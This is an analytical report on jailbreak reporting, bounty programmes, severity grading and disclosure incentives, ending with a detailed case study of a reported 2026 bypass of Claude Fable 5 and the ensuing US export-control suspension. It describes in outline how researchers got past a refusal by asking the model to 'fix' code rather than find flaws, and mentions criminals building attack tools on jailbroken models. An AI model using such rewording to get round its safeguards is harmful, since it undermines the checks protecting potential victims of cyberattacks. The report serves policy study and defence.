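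In the other case, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a hacker known as Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. Antipov says other criminals began to test and share this technique. In a third case, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts used to develop malware. It linked them to Russian-speaking criminal groups partly because the users had carelessly posted evidence of their work on Telegram.

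### Missing cases

Known cases can prove that a kind of misuse happens, but not how common it is. Developers choose what to publish, and Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Known cases also overrepresent people who are easy to catch. Anthropic treats open malice as a sign that a biology user is not very sophisticated, since a careful one would disguise every request as ordinary research.

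Misuse of open-weight models leaves no logs for developers to examine, and attackers who start with a hosted model can later switch to models the developer can't monitor. A consultant used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models, so it can keep operating even though Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

Figures reported without a total to compare them with have the same problem. Guru and colleagues found that the share of attackers with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year they studied to 56.1% in the second. They chose the 832 accounts because there was enough detail to classify the users' methods, and they don't give the total number of banned accounts. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but the increase may also reflect better detection, as Guru and colleagues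 acknowledge, or fuller notes on the serious cases. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the September report doesn't give broader figures on the scale of misuse either.

### The figures that would give a rate

To estimate how often attackers succeed, a developer would need to count failed attempts as well as successes.

Suppose a developer reviews a month of traffic and finds 50,000 malicious requests for hacking help. Its safeguards blocked 49,000, and the other 1,000 got useful answers. Those answers went to 200 accounts, 150 of which the developer banned within a day. The success rate in real use is then 2%, even if a third party measured 60% in a test. If the developer also recorded which technique each request used, it could tell whether a published jailbreak had caused a rise in attempts.

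These figures are hard to interpret on their own. The number of blocked requests rises when attackers try more often or when a developer makes its classifiers stricter. The number of banned accounts includes people who broke other rules, such as using Claude from an unsupported country. Zero detected cases could mean that safeguards stopped 100,000 attempts or that nobody tried.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long fixes take. No developer is known to publish all of these figures for each model. They would show how long techniques stay usable, but not how many attackers use them. Only developers' logs could show that, and only for hosted models.

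The logs would still omit misuse that nobody noticed, but a developer could estimate it from a second source. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools. If outsiders report 40 malicious accounts in a year, and the developer's tools had already flagged 30 of them, the tools seem to catch about 75% of such accounts. If the tools flagged 900 accounts in total, there were probably about 1,200, so they missed around 300. Biologists use the same method to count fish. It assumes that the two sources find accounts independently, which is doubtful here. A criminal who boasts on Telegram is probably also careless with prompts, and therefore easier for both sources to find. In that case, the tools would have missed more than 300 accounts.

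For open-weight models, investigators have to start from the victims. *Forbidden Hyena hacktivists use AI‑generated scripts against Russian companies* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, puts the share of AI-assisted attacks on Russian companies in 2025 at below 1%. The denominator is attacks, and the figure includes attackers whom no developer could have monitored. But investigators can count only the attacks they recognise as AI-assisted. They identified Forbidden Hyena's scripts because AI had obviously written them, and an attacker who tidied up the code, or used a model only for planning, might leave no such sign.

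## Incentives of those who report and those who grade

Nearly everyone who publishes a jailbreak finding gains something from it, and the company that rates its severity is usually the one that made the model. These incentives don't make the finding or the rating wrong, but they affect which findings become public, how reporters describe them, and how much a finding should change a reader's estimate of the risk.

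### What reporters gain

Bounty hunters earn money and rank, so they look for what the rules reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got answers to five biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Someone who got expert help with only one question might receive a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion, although an attacker interested in a single pathogen might need only one answer. Bounty findings are likely to be reliable on the set task, because the payer checks them, but uninformative about anything else. The public rarely learns how many people tried and failed.

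Pay affects who looks for jailbreaks. A bounty hunter with a 10% chance of being first to a $25,000 prize can expect $2,500 for what may be weeks of work. Finding software flaws can pay much better. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI more than quadrupled its typical rewards for medium to critical security flaws in November 2026. The new maximum is more than three times what the company offers for a universal biology jailbreak. So a lack of jailbreak reports may partly mean that good hackers have found better-paid work.

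Academics need publications, and a new attack is easier to publish if it beats the old ones. Suppose 20 teams each try a worthless idea, and each has a 5% chance of a misleadingly good result. There is a 64% chance that at least one team gets such a result. If journals publish only the successes, readers never hear of the other attempts. The evidence that this happens with jailbreaks is indirect. Huang and colleagues gave their own attack 392 answers per request and the older attack only one, and researchers tend to publish the success rate of an attack's best version. They may not intend to mislead anyone, but people have less reason to look for a mistake that makes their own method look good. Academics usually publish their methods, which allowed Chouldechova and colleagues to find the problem with the 392 answers.

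A company that sells protection for chatbots benefits when chatbots look unsafe. Companies that sell testing to developers have conflicting incentives, because they need jailbreaks to seem like a serious problem but also want developers to hire them again. Gray Swan, for example, helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for its autumn contest on prompt injection. The sponsorship doesn't seem to have led to flattering results for Google. Gray Swan's public tracker lists Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards as about four times as likely as GPT-6.2 Astra's to break on a single attempt in the chemical weapons category. But Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, and participants sign non-disclosure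 agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether the private results are worse.

Public jailbreakers mostly gain attention, which is greatest in the first days after a launch, before anyone has had time to check their claims. Their posts are therefore likely to overstate how broad and useful a technique is. In June 2026, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5 on sensitive cyber and chemistry topics, and posted screenshots. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* describes the public evidence as disputed, and Anthropic denied that the posts proved a real jailbreak. Not all such posts are bids for fame, though. Longpre and colleagues say so many jailbreaks end up on social media partly because reporting channels are hard to find.

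Competitors have the most obvious reason to exaggerate. Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards were much weaker than Claude's would be more convincing if someone else repeated the comparison. The bypass behind the Fable 5 export controls came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, even though investors might be expected to keep quiet about a flaw that could cost them money.

Government testers have nothing to sell, but they have budgets to defend, which could favour alarming results, and they need developers to give them early access, which could favour tactful ones. There is little evidence of either bias. AISI has published alarming results, such as finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and encouraging ones, such as the increasing time its experts need to find them.

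### Why developers may understate severity

A developer that rates a jailbreak as severe may have to pay a larger bounty, explain itself to customers and governments, and block more requests, including harmless ones. A lower rating avoids most of this. Developers also like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, and a severe finding undermines that claim.

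Liability may discourage developers from examining a report at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of its model's risks could later help victims prove negligence. They also note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, then backed away from it after a public backlash. This shows that developers worry about lawsuits, but not that they ignore jailbreak reports for that reason. xAI sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply, which may have been due to fear of liability or to having too few staff to handle reports.

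Some resistance to high ratings is reasonable. Anthropic lost almost three weeks of Fable 5 sales over a single finding. If a developer treated every report as an emergency, it would lose customers, and its engineers would have less time for the findings that matter.

The direct evidence that developers understate the severity of findings comes mainly from the people who report them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models before release for many developers. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own deadlines for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. A dispute about severity doesn't show which side is wrong, and testers have their own reasons to rate their discoveries highly. Outsiders can't settle the question because they don't see the cases. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective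 Altruism Forum, makes this complaint about OpenAI. Low payouts might mean that its systems are robust, that few people are looking for flaws, or that it accepts as few findings as possible as successes.

Developers can also gain from making AI seem dangerous. A model that could help hackers break into a bank sounds worth investing in, and an established company may welcome regulation that smaller competitors can't afford. Inside the company, a frightening result can help a safety team get a bigger budget. But these are stronger reasons to exaggerate a model's abilities than the holes in its safeguards. A company can appeal to investors by saying that its model is powerful and secure, and a severe jailbreak contradicts the claim that it is secure. Developers are therefore more likely to understate jailbreaks of their own models than to overstate them.

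Asking an outsider to check the rating helps, but less so if the developer chooses the outsider. During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic showed the jailbreak report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who said that Anthropic was not paying her. She concluded that the model had worked as intended, in an interview with *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2026). Moussouris does not automatically side with software companies, and has publicly asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company about its own faults. But a company that consulted several experts could publicise only the most favourable opinion.

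### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

The main channels differ in who can use them, whether they pay, and what the reporter may publish.

| Channel | Who can report | Reward | What the reporter may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Applicants OpenAI accepts | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, less for partial success | Nothing, under an NDA |
| Anthropic's bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Applicants Anthropic accepts | Up to $25,000 when it opened in May 2025 | Nothing without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
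| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | None | The finding, once the reporter and Anthropic have agreed on timing |
| Bug bounties at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Nobody, because jailbreaks are out of scope | None | – |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | None | Whatever the reporter chooses |

OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty from a temporary contest into an ongoing private programme in July, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic's weapons bounty also began as a short campaign. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), Anthropic invited experienced red-teamers to apply and gave them until 18 May that year.

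Neither company's public bounty fills the gap. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that covers, for example, prompt injections that work at least half the time, but it excludes jailbreaks. Its examples are jailbreaks that only make a model rude or produce information that is easy to find with a search engine. That is a sensible test of uplift, but unless OpenAI makes an exception, the exclusion also covers jailbreaks that would pass it. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks in the May 2026 rules for its general security bounty and asks people to email them instead. OpenAI's increase in rewards in November didn't fill the gap either, because it was for security flaws.

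An NDA on a biology jailbreak is meant to stop the finder from posting a working prompt that someone could use to get help with a weapon before the developer fixes the flaw. But the agreements restrict much more than that. OpenAI's covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication, and Anthropic's continues to apply after a repair. Under coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in software security, a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it once the company has fixed it or an agreed period has passed. An NDA with no end date prevents that publication, so the public loses the chance to learn how many jailbreaks people find and how long repairs take.

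Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a developer can work without an NDA, and it lets reporters tell other affected companies. Anthropic launched it on the bug bounty platform HackerOne after the Fable 5 dispute and was still inviting submissions in late November 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure, not the size of the risk, explains why the channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks is open while the one for weapons jailbreaks is closed. That may be part of it, but secrecy is also easier to justify for weapon instructions, because no software update can protect people from a pathogen. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also note Anthropic's warning that researchers without well-paid channels might sell jailbreaks on the black market. The cyber programme does little to prevent this because it is unpaid.

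### Legal risk

Testing a model for harmful outputs usually breaks the developer's terms of use, so a researcher risks at least losing their account. Software companies often reduce this risk with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. Anthropic's security bounty includes one for people who follow its rules, as judged in Anthropic's "sole determination". Those rules put jailbreaks out of scope but give an email address for reporting them, so it's unclear whether the promise protects someone who does. A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it, not prosecutors or other developers.

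In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called on developers to protect independent researchers, drawing on a paper by 34 experts in fields including law and security. Anonymous reporting would also protect researchers, but Longpre and colleagues found that only three of the 12 systems they surveyed allowed it.

Possessing child sexual abuse images can be a crime whatever the purpose, so a researcher who proves that a model produces them may commit an offence by keeping the proof. Only one of the 12 systems had guidance for reporters on this. Jailbreaks of this kind are therefore probably underreported, and the same may be true of any others that a university's lawyers would prefer its staff to avoid. The people who publish anyway are more likely to be pseudonymous or unusually tolerant of risk, and their claims are harder to check.

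### FLARE-AI and the proposed clearing house

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on many models currently has to tell each company separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Their system, FLARE-AI, collects the information once, through six required questions, and produces a report that any recipient's software can read. The version they released on 1 July 2026 was a demonstration that delivered reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

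One of FLARE-AI's routes leads to CERT/CC, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that specialists there review each report and, if they think it's warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a standard public identifier. This would make it harder for a developer to hide a report, but FLARE-AI doesn't pay reporters, and the developer still decides whether to fix anything.

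Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and set up an independent clearing house for jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, and grade them against a common rubric with help from outside specialists. It would then alert all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for developers to fix the problem. Afterwards the researcher could publish with credit and collect a developer-funded bounty. Until the clearing house exists, they ask developers to limit their NDAs to harmful outputs and full prompts, publish their grading rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals.

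The main advantage of a common grader is that the company with the most to lose from a severe rating would no longer assign it. Ratings would also be comparable between companies. Gleave has an interest here, since FAR.AI tests chatbots but doesn't sell them, and relying more on outside testers would raise the standing of organisations like his. His interest matters little for the criticism of NDAs, because OpenAI's own pages confirm its terms, but more for the claim that developers routinely play down severity, which rests largely on the two authors' experience.

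A clearing house would have its own problems. A single archive of working jailbreaks for every leading model would be a valuable target for thieves. Developers that fund the bounties could threaten to stop paying if they disliked the grades. A clearing house that published jailbreak statistics might also come to depend on the problem looking serious, as the testing companies do.

Google doubts that disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on reporting tools inside its products. The two researchers tried a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content, which sent no acknowledgement, and a form for legal complaints, which came with a warning that Google might not act on a complaint. Neither tool let the researchers explain how a jailbreak worked. They also dispute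 that repairs must be slow, because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

Google has a point that a jailbreak is often a symptom of a general weakness, whereas a software flaw usually has a specific repair. Within three weeks, Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report, but it may not have fixed what made the technique possible. Still, this is a better argument for a longer embargo than for having no channel, because a company that needs a year to fix a weakness has more reason to hear about it early.

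### How much an announcement should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how selective reporting affects what readers learn. In terms of odds,

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a finding is severe, divided by the probability of seeing it if the finding isn't. Suppose 2% of jailbreak findings are severe, which gives odds of 2 to 98. If reporters are twice as likely to announce a severe finding as one that isn't, the likelihood ratio is 2, and an announcement raises the odds to 4 to 98, a probability of about 4%. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise them to 40 to 98, or about 29%.

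The table shows this for 1,000 hypothetical findings, of which 20 are severe. Each row after the first starts again from all 1,000.

| Findings | Severe | Not severe | Share that are severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Announced, if reporters announce 80% of severe findings and 40% of others | 16 | 392 | 3.9% |
| Confirmed by a strong signal, if it appears for 60% of severe findings and 3% of others | 12 | 29 | 29% |
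| Announced, if NDAs cut the share of severe findings that reporters announce to 20% | 4 | 392 | 1.0% |

In the last row, announced findings are less likely to be severe than unannounced ones. If bounties attract the most dangerous jailbreaks and NDAs then keep them secret, the public mostly sees the less dangerous ones. Silence also becomes less reassuring, because the severe share of unannounced findings rises from 0.7% (4 of 592) without NDAs to 2.6% (16 of 604) with them, which is above the share among all findings. Nobody outside the companies knows which situation is closer to the truth.

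The same arithmetic applies to developers' ratings. Suppose a developer labels 95% of non-severe findings "minor", but also 60% of severe ones. A "minor" label then lowers the probability that a finding is severe only from 2% to 1.3%, because the developer would probably have used that label either way. If the developer instead admits that the finding is severe, the probability rises to 14%, so an admission against the company's own interest is much stronger evidence than a denial.

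All of these results depend on the starting figure. If 20% of findings were severe, perhaps because the model was very capable and poorly guarded, the weak signal alone would raise the probability to 33%. The results also depend on whether the signals are independent. A second signal that is five times as likely for severe findings as for others, and otherwise unrelated to the first, would raise the 29% to 67%. Ten news stories about the same screenshot are not independent, so they add almost no evidence beyond the screenshot itself.

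### Which features of a report carry weight

A feature of a jailbreak report is evidence of severity only if it appears more often in reports of severe findings than in other reports. Alarming language and screenshots don't meet that test, since anyone can supply them for a trivial jailbreak.

Replication is better evidence, because if a second team can reproduce the result from the write-up, the first team didn't fake it or get lucky. It is most convincing when the second team would have preferred to fail. OpenAI, for example, reproduced the jailbreaks that AISI had found in GPT-5.6. But replication mostly confirms that the bypass works, since a jailbreak that produces rude jokes replicates just as well as one that produces weapon instructions.

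An expert's check is direct evidence of severity. A virologist who compares the output with what an attacker could get elsewhere will rarely mistake something useless for serious help, so a positive verdict might well be 20 times as likely for a severe finding as for a non-severe one. This likelihood ratio falls quickly if the expert makes mistakes. If the expert wrongly confirmed 15% of non-severe findings rather than 3%, the probability of severity after a positive verdict would be 7.5% instead of 29%.

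Testers can avoid selective reporting by committing in advance to the requests, the attacks, the number of tries and the judge, and by promising to publish whatever happens. Readers then don't have to allow for the possibility that the result was published only because the attack succeeded. Reporting failures also reduces the problem, because it shows where the technique stopped working and how much the testers tried before they succeeded.

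SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) has several of these features. It states when SecureBio received each version and which safeguards were on. With the outer classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test of whether it would help people evade biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. The report includes all three results, though a reporter seeking attention could have published only the first and a developer seeking reassurance only the last. But SecureBio depends on OpenAI for early access, and it published the report on 2 December, about two weeks after the model's release. Readers can't tell whether it would have been as frank about a flaw that OpenAI had left unfixed.

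## The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Amazon researchers' bypass of Claude Fable 5 led to the model's suspension in June 2026. The dispute is a real case on which to test the ideas of uplift, effort, breadth and exposure. Few people have read the researchers' report, and most of those who have described it had something to gain or lose.

### From release to restored access

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called US officials about a jailbreak on Thursday evening, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. An official said the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said officials phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take the model down, and offered no details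 of the threat.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government seems to have wanted this. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* account of a call that evening. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the order meant the company couldn't offer the model, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied, "That's the point." Nolan (2026) points out in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

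On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity, and that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

### What the Amazon researchers did

Amazon has not published the report. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, the company did not confirm that it had tested the model. Most of what the public knows about the report comes from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, the security expert Anthropic asked to review it. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

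Moussouris describes the experiment in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the website of her company, Luta Security. The researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted, for security problems. Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code instead, and turned the output into scripts that test the repairs through several manual steps.

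*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) explains that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so the same process could help an attacker. The attacker could ask for a repaired copy of someone else's program and compare it with the original to see what changed.

Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which sounds slightly worse than Moussouris's account. The two may be describing the same thing, because a script can test a repair by attacking the flaw and checking whether the attack still works, but outsiders can't tell without the report.

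### The officials' case

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave the administration's version in a post on X, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide Just 72 Hours After Becoming*. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote. He added that a company known for putting safety first had put a consumer product ahead of safety.

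The best argument for the officials' position is that a bypass might also expose other capabilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the system card for both, reports that Mythos 5 scores far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks such as developing exploits. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, because its classifiers detect them and hand them to Opus 4.8. Anyone who got past the safeguards completely would therefore have a much stronger hacking tool than the public was supposed to have.

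On this view, it hardly matters that the researchers found only minor flaws. thezvi, who rejects the argument, illustrates it with a bear that has eaten only two flowers but is worrying because it is out of its cage. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argued that if someone could easily jailbreak the safeguards, Fable could pose dangers of a kind that would prompt government intervention in other industries.

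In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the decision to the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a congresswoman asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. That evaluation isn't public, so nobody outside the government can tell whether it covered Amazon's technique or only the general danger of Mythos-level models.

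### The case that the bypass was narrow

On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the finding as a narrow potential jailbreak. The demonstration the company had seen found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, no leading developer could release a new one. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

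Anthropic later attributed the finding to its safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. It had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its view, Amazon's technique got one borderline behaviour past the classifiers, but no clearly harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits.

The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't quite match Anthropic's own description of the classifiers, which places finding vulnerabilities among the *ambiguous* requests, between the safety margin and the clearly harmful ones. Working exploit code, even for one simple flaw, seems even closer to what the classifiers are meant to stop. Anthropic can still call this jailbreak minor, because it allows that a minor jailbreak may sometimes reach ambiguous behaviour. But describing the finding as "only in the safety margin" makes it sound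 more harmless than it is under the company's own categories.

Moussouris went further and denied that the technique was a bypass. She argued that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that no one could remove the model's ability to do this without making it worse at defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris said her colleagues had not read the paper, so their letter is useful evidence about what other models can do, but not about what the researchers did.

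A commenter on *The Once and Future Fable 2*, a blog post about the shutdown, raised a fair objection to Moussouris's argument. Anthropic had designed Fable 5 to block even innocent-looking security questions because attackers ask them too, so if users could get answers by rewording such a question, a safeguard had failed. Fable 5 did refuse to look for flaws and then find them when asked to fix the code, and Anthropic later thought this worth blocking. It therefore makes sense to call the technique a jailbreak, but that doesn't show how dangerous it was.

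The parties also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says the company's initial position was that this was not a real issue and it would do nothing. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic says the company received no details and never refused to fix anything. Both sources may be partly right. Amodei clearly declined to withdraw the model voluntarily, but that is different from refusing to fix it, and Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes.

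### What each party had at stake

Amazon had a reason to keep quiet, because a long shutdown could have hurt its investment in Anthropic. IBTimes UK reports that Amazon has committed $13 billion to Anthropic and pledged up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over a decade. But Amazon also had reasons to speak up. It competes with Anthropic for business customers, and it sells cloud services to governments, so it had an interest in being helpful to officials.

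It's also unclear why Amazon ran the tests. Nolan cites a *Politico* source who said the government had asked for Amazon's feedback on the model. A *Wired* reporter quoted by thezvi said Amazon regularly tests models that run on its software. The *Financial Times* reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised only broad concerns about frontier models. If officials asked whether Fable 5 would give away any cyberattack information at all, the answer was almost certain to be yes and should have changed few minds. An unprompted warning from a company with billions of dollars invested in Anthropic would be much stronger evidence that its researchers were worried.

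Anthropic was losing sales and had just filed to go public. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the government could have endangered the offering. Anthropic therefore had incentives to play down the finding in its 12 June statement and to sound conciliatory on 30 June.

The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk. Officials said that dispute was unrelated. But CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that export controls on AI may sometimes be justified, questioned whether national security was the real motive. Once officials had taken such a drastic step, they also had a reason to describe the threat as serious.

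Moussouris said Anthropic wasn't paying her, but she already had strong views on the subject. She had spent years negotiating exemptions from international export controls for defensive security work. An administration source complained to Axios that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat", but that doesn't affect whether she described the experiment accurately.

### The reported link to China

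Semafor's article *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one source for the claim that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of having accessed Mythos. It does not say that anyone used Amazon's jailbreak. Nolan, however, cited Semafor as reporting that the government suspected such a group of having already used the jailbreak, which would suggest that the danger was not just hypothetical.

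The suspicion probably came from an earlier dispute. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* relays a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The administration believed the company had ties to China, and Anthropic revoked its access. An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak.

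If a hostile group did get into Mythos this way, that would be a serious failure of access control, but it wouldn't show how well Fable 5's classifiers work, because someone who can already use the less restricted model doesn't need to jailbreak Fable 5. Concern about access might help explain why the controls also covered Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had released that model only to trusted partners.

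### Anthropic's replication and repair

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could produce the same outputs the researchers got from Fable 5. It reports that many of them, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that all eight models it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration. If this is right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers almost no uplift over tools they already had.

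Anthropic ran these tests itself and has not said how many attempts each model needed or what hints it received. Another commenter on *The Once and Future Fable 2* doubted that a weaker model could search a whole codebase without raising many false alarms. Even so, the replication is unlikely to be badly wrong. The flaws were simple by Anthropic's account, and Amazon and the government, which were working with the company when it published the result, could have contradicted it.

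Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. The classifier seems to block the technique, but she was right that a fix would weaken the model, since it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more.

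When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in the replication. A user may therefore get the same answer, so the repair does little to keep the outputs in Amazon's report away from attackers. It would matter more if the technique could have obtained something from Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 can't provide. The repair also gave the government a concrete reason to lift the controls.

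According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both are extraordinarily strong. CAISI does not seem to have said so publicly. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Director had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, which might explain why. But CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September, so any such order either didn't last or didn't cover every model.

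If Anthropic relayed the judgement accurately, it is in some tension with Kessler's testimony, because CAISI, which he named as the government's assessor, thought highly of the safeguards that the government had acted against. But strong safeguards can still have a flaw, and Anthropic doesn't report what CAISI thought of this one.

### Success rate, effort, breadth and exposure

Nobody has published an attack success rate for the technique on the original safeguards. Anthropic's 99% figure applies only to the new classifier, and readers don't know how many cases Anthropic tested, how much they varied, or whether repeated attempts would get more requests through. Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

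Finding the technique took little effort, since it used ordinary language and the researchers found it within three days. Turning the result into an attack would have taken more work. The researchers needed several manual steps to produce their test scripts, and an attacker would also need the target's source code, which is easy to get for open-source software but usually not for commercial products.

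Other testers had already got past Fable 5's safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the system card's report that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agentic tasks within days. Officials who feared that experts could get around the safeguards therefore had better evidence than Amazon's report, and it was available on the day of release. But Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak implies that AISI's technique was also limited in range.

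Anthropic called the bypass narrow, meaning that it unlocked one kind of behaviour. The technique might still work on many targets, because people can ask a model to repair almost any program. Amazon's technique worked on several vulnerabilities, so it would not get the lowest rating for breadth on CJS, Anthropic's own severity scale. Nobody has reported whether it also worked on large, unfamiliar codebases.

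The public record is most informative about exposure. Moussouris described the technique publicly only after Fable 5 had gone offline, and the new classifier was in place when the model came back. Only people who had found the technique themselves or heard about it privately could have used it in the three days before the shutdown. There is no public evidence that a malicious user did.

Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, but the logs may not help much with this technique. Programmers constantly ask models to fix code, and an attacker who did the same would look like one of them. Anthropic later found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models, but that is only weak evidence that nobody used the technique.

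### Whether the technique could have reached more

The public evidence supports the claim that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little uplift, but it doesn't rule out the technique producing something more dangerous. The researchers used flaws they already knew about, and at least some were easy enough for much weaker models to find. A model that could find only easy flaws might therefore have done as well as one with all of Mythos 5's abilities.

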